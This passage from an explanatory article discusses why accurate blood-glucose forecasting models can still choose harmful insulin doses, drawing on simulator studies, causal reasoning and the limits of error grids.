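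Time below 70 fell by 2.9 percentage points, or 42 minutes a day, four times the largest change Puhr and colleagues saw in real users. The comparison is loose, since the app warns earlier and of milder lows. But The Medical Republic's *AI glucose prediction shows promise in diabetes care* reports that no patients received the intervention, and the size of the benefit depends on how the simulated users behave. In an earlier, smaller version, *Evaluating Glycemic Benefits of an AI-driven Glucose Prediction App*, the simulated users ate 15 grams of fast carbohydrate after a low warning and 30 grams of slow carbohydrate at 22:30 when the night risk was high. Real users may sleep through the notification, eat far more than 10 grams, or ignore the app after a week of false alarms.

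When everyone responded to the warnings, increasing the sugar taken per warning from 10 to 15 grams cut the time below 70 mg/dL by another 0.3 percentage points, about four minutes a day, and raised average glucose by 6 mg/dL.

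## Forecasts used to choose insulin doses

An alarm needs one forecast at a time, but software that chooses an insulin dose needs one for every dose it might choose. For someone about to eat, it may predict four hours of glucose for each of three boluses, of 3, 6 and 8 units, and pick the dose with the best predicted curve. The person takes only one of those doses, but the forecasts for the others help determine which one the software picks.

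This method is called model-based control. Many automated insulin delivery systems use a version called model predictive control, in which the software plans a series of doses, delivers only the first, and plans again when the next reading arrives. The forecasting model is usually simple. Linear models are common because they suit controller design, according to De Carli, Licini and colleagues in *Meta-Learning in Biologically Informed Recurrent Neural Networks for Personalized System Identification*. Some researchers have tried learned models instead. Aiello, Jaloli and Cescon (2023), in *Model Predictive Control (MPC) of an Artificial Pancreas with Data-Driven Learning*, put a data-driven glucose predictor into such a controller and tested it in simulation.

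Dolatpour Fathkouhi, Lee and Shakeri (2026), in *Interventional Flow Matching*, express the difficulty with notation from the study of causation. A model trained on recordings estimates

p(glucose | history, dose)

which describes what glucose did on the occasions when people took that dose. A controller needs

p(glucose | history, do(dose))

which describes what glucose would do if someone set the dose to that value. The two can differ because people choose their doses for reasons, such as a meal or a rising reading, that also affect glucose.

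### Three models that fit the same recordings

Suppose 10 grams of carbohydrate raise a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers it by 50. The person always takes one unit for every 10 grams. They start a 60-gram meal at 150 mg/dL, take six units, and are back at 150 four hours later.

A correct model and a model in which neither food nor insulin has any effect both predict this outcome. A third model has both effects backwards, with each gram of carbohydrate lowering glucose by 1 mg/dL and each unit of insulin raising it by 10. The changes of −60 and +60 cancel out, so it also predicts 150. The table shows what the three models predict for this meal with other doses.

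| Bolus (units) | Correct model | No effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 150 | 120 |
| 6 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 8 | 50 | 150 | 170 |

The recordings contain only the middle row, so training on them cannot distinguish the models. With a target of 120 mg/dL, software that used the reversed model would choose three units and leave the person's glucose at 300 mg/dL. For eight units, the reversed model would predict 170 mg/dL, which is in range, but the person's glucose would reach 50 mg/dL.

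Real doses vary more than this, because people miscount carbohydrates and add insulin when their glucose is high. But meals and boluses are strongly correlated in real recordings too, including OhioT1DM.

### Better forecasts, worse doses

Lee, Pop-Busui and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting*, tested whether the more accurate of two forecasting models also leads to better insulin doses. They used ten virtual adults from the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of equations for how the body handles glucose and insulin. The FDA accepts the simulator in place of preclinical trials of automated insulin delivery.

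For each virtual adult they generated 100 days on a standard treatment plan, with steady basal insulin and a bolus in proportion to the carbohydrates in each meal, plus extra insulin in the bolus if glucose was above 150 mg/dL. To imitate human error, they made the carbohydrate counts up to 20% too high or too low and gave each bolus up to 15 minutes before or after the meal. They then trained a separate LSTM for each adult on 70 of the days to forecast glucose four hours ahead.

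The study compared the LSTM with the forecasting rules in Loop, the open-source dosing system. Loop uses fixed curves, rather than learning from recordings, to calculate the effects of insulin and carbohydrates separately, then adds them up. In one such curve, the effect of insulin peaks after 75 minutes and ends after six hours.

Next, each model chose the boluses. At every meal, the software drew 50 random doses between zero and a personal maximum, and the model forecast four hours of glucose for each. The software scored each predicted value b with a risk function:

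risk(b) = 10 × [3.355 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.793)]²

The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL and rises faster below that value than above it, reaching about 50 at a glucose of 50 mg/dL but 16 at 250 mg/dL. The software added up the risks along each curve, giving later values slightly less weight, and delivered the dose with the lowest total.

| | LSTM | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE at 30 minutes, standard doses (mg/dL) | 11.6 | 18.5 |
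| RMSE at 30 minutes, candidate doses | 20.7 | 24.0 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, candidate doses | 54.1 | 49.9 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, only candidates that fit the training pattern | 22.7 | 48.7 |
| RMSE at 4 hours, only candidates outside it | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Time in range (%) | 77.1 | 86.2 |
| Time below 70 mg/dL (%) | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Time above 180 mg/dL (%) | 17.4 | 10.1 |

On the usual test, the LSTM was far more accurate. When it chose the doses, the virtual adults spent about two hours a day less in range than with Loop, with more time both below 70 and above 180 mg/dL. (The time figures are medians.)

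The four-hour errors explain the reversal. When a meal and bolus were similar to pairs in the training data, the LSTM's error was less than half of Loop's. For other pairs, the LSTM's error almost tripled, while Loop's barely changed. Loop's forecasts were poor throughout, with errors near 50 mg/dL, but they changed in the right direction when the dose changed, which matters most when comparing doses.

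Lee and colleagues also tested each model on a meal without insulin, and on insulin without a meal. Loop's forecasts were close to the simulator's curves. The LSTM predicted too small a rise in glucose after the meal, and it predicted that glucose would also rise after the insulin.

Lee and colleagues do not conclude that rules are better than machine learning. They tested ten virtual adults, one control method and mealtime boluses only. The comparison may also have favored Loop, because a simulator can supply each virtual patient's exact insulin sensitivity, which real users have to estimate. But someone choosing a model by its RMSE on ordinary days would have picked the wrong one for this task.

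### How pumps add to the problem

The data for that experiment came from a plan in which doses followed meals. Lee and colleagues suspected that recordings from automated pumps might cause less trouble, since the link between meals and insulin is looser there. But automated pumps create another misleading association, between insulin and glucose itself:

1. Someone's glucose starts to rise, perhaps because of a snack they did not log.
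2. The pump delivers more insulin in response.
3. The insulin takes more than an hour to reach its full effect, so glucose keeps rising for a while.
4. The recording now shows extra insulin followed by higher glucose.
5. A model trained on many such recordings predicts higher glucose whenever it receives more insulin as an input.

On recorded days, extra insulin is a sign that glucose is rising, so learning this association makes a model's forecasts more accurate. It makes them less accurate only when someone changes the dose for another reason.

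The problem grows when the model receives future doses as an input, which it must if software is to compare possible doses. Suppose a model makes a forecast at noon, and the recording shows the pump raising basal insulin at 12:40. The pump did so because glucose was high or rising by then, so the model can lower its training error by using that dose as a clue to the glucose value it has to predict.

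Missing meal records have a similar effect. One person in OhioT1DM logged only 31 of at least 141 expected meals. If glucose rises after a bolus and no meal was logged, the bolus is the only recorded event that could explain the rise.

### Changing the dose in a simulator

Namazi and Shakeri used 100 virtual adults from the same simulator, treated by a simulated version of Control-IQ, to test how forecasting models respond to changed insulin doses. They trained seven models on ordinary days. For the 20 virtual adults in the test set, they then simulated the same four hours several times, keeping the history and later meals fixed and changing only the insulin. In some runs they multiplied the basal rate by a factor between zero and four. In others they added a bolus of up to three times the person's average.

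Because the simulator gives the outcome for every dose, the researchers could check whether each forecast moved in the right direction and whether the model would have picked the best available dose. Random guessing would find the best of the nine basal rates 11% of the time and the best of the fourteen boluses 7% of the time.

| Model | Right direction, basal (%) | Right direction, bolus (%) | Best basal rate chosen (%) | Best bolus chosen (%) |
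|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | 4.7 | 85.7 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| GRU | 9.5 | 76.2 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
| PatchMLP | 5.9 | 76.4 | 11.3 | 30.0 |
| Glimmer\* | 5.6 | 73.4 | 5.0 | 31.3 |
| AttenGluco | 5.5 | 61.7 | 7.5 | 13.8 |
| iTransformer | 6.1 | 47.8 | 7.5 | 11.3 |
| DLinear | no response | no response | 7.5 | 6.3 |

When the basal rate changed, six of the seven models predicted the wrong direction in more than 90% of cases. Random guessing would be wrong about half the time, so these models had learned the effect backwards. Using a simpler model does not prevent the problem, because ARIMAX, which has few parameters and is not a neural network, made the worst basal forecasts.

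DLinear, which gave the best low-glucose warnings in the two trials that included adults, uses only past glucose, so its forecast can't respond to insulin. This makes it useless for choosing doses. Its estimates of the effect of basal insulin were still closer to the truth than those of the other six models, because predicting no effect is a smaller error than predicting the opposite effect.

The simulated data support the pump-behavior explanation. On ordinary days, each additional unit of basal insulin was associated with glucose 65.5 mg/dL higher afterwards. When Namazi and Shakeri changed the rate themselves, each additional unit lowered glucose by 11.5 mg/dL. For boluses, the misleading association was much weaker, at +7.5 mg/dL per unit compared with a true effect of −3.3, which may be why the models handled boluses better. Namazi and Shakeri caution that these figures do not prove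 a single cause.

ARIMAX was the best model at predicting the direction of bolus effects, but it chose the best bolus less often than random guessing would. Ranking doses also requires predicting the size and timing of the effect. For basal insulin, following any of the models led to higher simulated risk than keeping Control-IQ's plan.

Some of the dose results depend on the scoring. The best dose was the one with the lowest risk over four hours, with no penalty for insulin still active at the end, so the scoring may favor large doses that would cause low blood glucose later. The scoring also used information about future meals, which no pump has. Control-IQ's plan matched the best bolus only 3.8% of the time, so a low match rate does not prove that a dose is dangerous. However, limiting the doses to at most twice the usual insulin did not remove the poor choices.

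### Why no error grid can detect the fault

Every error grid plots a forecast against a later reading, and the reading shows what happened after the dose the person took. In the example of the 60-gram meal, the person took six units. All three models forecast 150 mg/dL for that dose and the reading was 150, so all three forecasts fall in zone A of the Clarke, consensus and DTS grids and in the "no risk" zone of the surveillance grid. The forecasts for three and eight units differ between models, but the person did not take those doses, so there are no readings to plot those forecasts against.

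In symbols, a grid compares f(d) with y(d), where f is the forecast, y the glucose that follows, and d the dose taken. A controller relies on the difference between two doses, so a test of a dosing model has to compare

f(d′) − f(d) with y(d′) − y(d)

for some other dose d′. Nobody can observe both y(d) and y(d′) for the same person at the same moment. Moving the zone borders or asking clinicians for better risk ratings does not supply the missing value. RMSE, temporal gain and counts of missed lows all have the same limitation, in addition to RMSE's other blind spots.

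Building clinical risk into the training loss does not help either, because the loss is calculated from the same pairs of forecasts and readings. In the simulator, Glimmer\* (PatchMLP with the GLIMMER loss) got the direction of the basal effect right in 5.6% of cases, compared with 5.9% for PatchMLP without that loss.

When Namazi and Shakeri trained the same kinds of model on real trial data, ARIMAX ranked worst on the consensus grid, with the largest share of forecasts in zones C to E in all four trials, but in the simulator it was the best at predicting the direction of bolus effects. The two tests used different training data, so the contrast is only suggestive.

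Once software started choosing doses from the model's forecasts, the doses would no longer follow the pattern in the training data, and the forecast errors would grow. An error grid could then show the fault, but the person would already have received the wrong doses.

### Telling apart two models of equal accuracy

Researchers can look for the fault beforehand by examining how a model uses its inputs. In *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, Prendin, Pavan and colleagues (2023) trained two LSTMs on six weeks of data from one woman in OhioT1DM. They chose her because she logged her meals and insulin carefully. One network received the raw insulin and carbohydrate records, and the other received them through fixed filters that estimate how much insulin and food is still active in the body.

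At 30 minutes, the RMSE was 21.4 mg/dL for the raw-input network and 21.7 for the filtered one. At 60 minutes, the RMSEs were 33.2 and 33.5, and the temporal gains were identical. By these measures, the raw-input network was very slightly better.

The researchers then used SHAP, a method from game theory that divides a forecast among its inputs. It measures how much the forecast changes when an input joins the others, and averages this over all combinations of inputs. In a linear model with weight β, the share of an input x is simply

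β × (x − average x)

If the weight of insulin is −20 mg/dL per unit and the average dose is 0.5 units, a dose of 3 units contributes −50 mg/dL to the forecast. Large insulin doses tended to push forecasts up in the raw-input network but mostly pushed them down in the filtered network, where carbohydrates pushed them up.

To see whether this mattered for treatment, the researchers replayed five periods after meals with a simulation fitted to the woman's own data. From two hours after a meal, software could suggest a correction bolus if glucose was above 180 mg/dL. It picked the dose i that minimized

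(forecast − 120)² + 10 × i²

With the raw-input network, the dosing method never suggested any insulin. If insulin appears to raise glucose and the forecast is already above 120 mg/dL, every dose increases both terms being minimized, so the best dose is zero. With the filtered network at the 30-minute horizon, median time in range rose from 60.9% to 80.7%, and no time was spent below 70 mg/dL.

In this case the reversed effect only left high glucose untreated. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the virtual adults also spent more time with low glucose, so the error does not always lead to cautious dosing.

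Choosing doses from short-horizon forecasts can also lead to too much insulin. The median total suggested dose was 4.3 units with 30-minute forecasts and 2.4 units with 60-minute forecasts. Insulin has little effect within 30 minutes, so it takes a larger dose to bring the forecast near the target. Lee and colleagues used four-hour forecasts to reduce the risk of too much insulin.

With only five periods from one person, this is a demonstration rather than a trial. SHAP also shows how the model uses its inputs, which may not match how they affect the body. If someone usually exercises after large meals, carbohydrates may appear to lower glucose when the exercise is what lowers it, and a reader needs to know the physiology to notice the mistake.

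### Building in the direction of the effect

The filters in the second network are one way to put physiology into a model, but they do not guarantee the right result. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) trained personal LSTMs on real data from 13 people in Manchester and the 12 in OhioT1DM. Even the plain version received estimates of active insulin and carbohydrates. The researchers then raised the active insulin in the input by different amounts and measured how the two-hour forecast changed.

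The plain LSTM had the lowest error for the next reading, but its forecast fell for only about 70% of the added doses. A second version also had to learn with parts of its glucose history hidden, so that it would rely more on the other inputs. This made the average response to insulin slightly positive. A third version added a penalty during training:

penalty = average of max(0, forecast with 1.5 × active insulin − original forecast)

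The penalty is positive only if more insulin raises the forecast. With this penalty and a matching one for carbohydrates, forecasts fell for 88% of the added insulin doses in the Manchester group and 93% in OhioT1DM. The response was even stronger when the penalties were kept but the glucose history was left visible, so it seems to come from the penalties rather than from hiding the history.

To be used for choosing doses, a model must also predict the size of insulin's effect correctly. In the Manchester group, the third version's two-hour forecast fell by 5.2 mg/dL per unit of insulin. According to these people's recorded treatment settings, one unit lowers their glucose by 32 mg/dL on average over its whole duration. If a third to a half of that drop occurs within two hours, the true two-hour drop is 11 to 16 mg/dL, two to three times what the model predicts. Software that relied on this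 model to reach a target in two hours would then give two to three times the insulin needed. Ibrahim and colleagues say that their test checks only the direction of the response, not its size or timing.

A penalty like theirs is also zero for a model that ignores insulin. Dolatpour Fathkouhi and colleagues avoid this by penalizing any response outside a set range. The range for insulin lies entirely below zero and the range for carbohydrates entirely above it, so the penalty also applies to a model with no response. The constraint limits the model's immediate sensitivity at each step, but not the total effect of a dose over several hours. On simulated patients, their model predicted the right direction of response to both inputs and forecast accurately on ordinary days.

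*Forecasting with Sparse but Informative Variables* (Rubin-Falcone, Lee and Wiens, 2023) separated the effect of meals and insulin from the rest of the forecast and used medical knowledge to constrain that effect. This lowered the RMSE on simulated data from 14.1 to 13.1 mg/dL, so built-in knowledge need not make forecasts less accurate. The same researchers then published *Learning control-ready forecasters for blood glucose management* (2024), which Namazi and Shakeri cite as a reason to test models on changed doses. Researchers train and select control-ready models for use in a controller, where the models must be accurate for doses people would not normally take.

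### What simulation cannot show

All the dosing results here come from simulations, because researchers can see what a different dose would have done only in a simulator. Simulations can show that a model is unsafe. A model that predicts the wrong direction of glucose change for virtual patients, whose bodies follow a fixed set of equations, should not control a real person's insulin.

Good results in a simulator are much weaker evidence than good results in people. Virtual patients are easier to forecast. Lee and colleagues' LSTM had an error of 11.6 mg/dL at 30 minutes on virtual patients, about half that of Prendin and colleagues' networks on a real person. Simulators may omit or simplify illness, stress, failing infusion sites and forgotten meals. A model with built-in physiology also has an advantage if its assumptions resemble the simulator's equations, and that advantage may not carry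 over to people.

Real recordings can show that the problem exists but rarely contain the unusual doses needed to measure it. *Deep learning-based blood glucose prediction in pediatric type 1 diabetes patients* describes a few such cases among children and adolescents, including boluses taken when blood glucose was already low. The model could not predict a suitable glucose curve for these cases because patients avoid such doses, so the training data lacked them.

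Researchers could measure the effect of insulin in people by randomly varying doses, so that the dose no longer depended on the factors that usually determine it. But they could safely vary doses only slightly, so they would still need a simulator to study the large errors that do the most harm.
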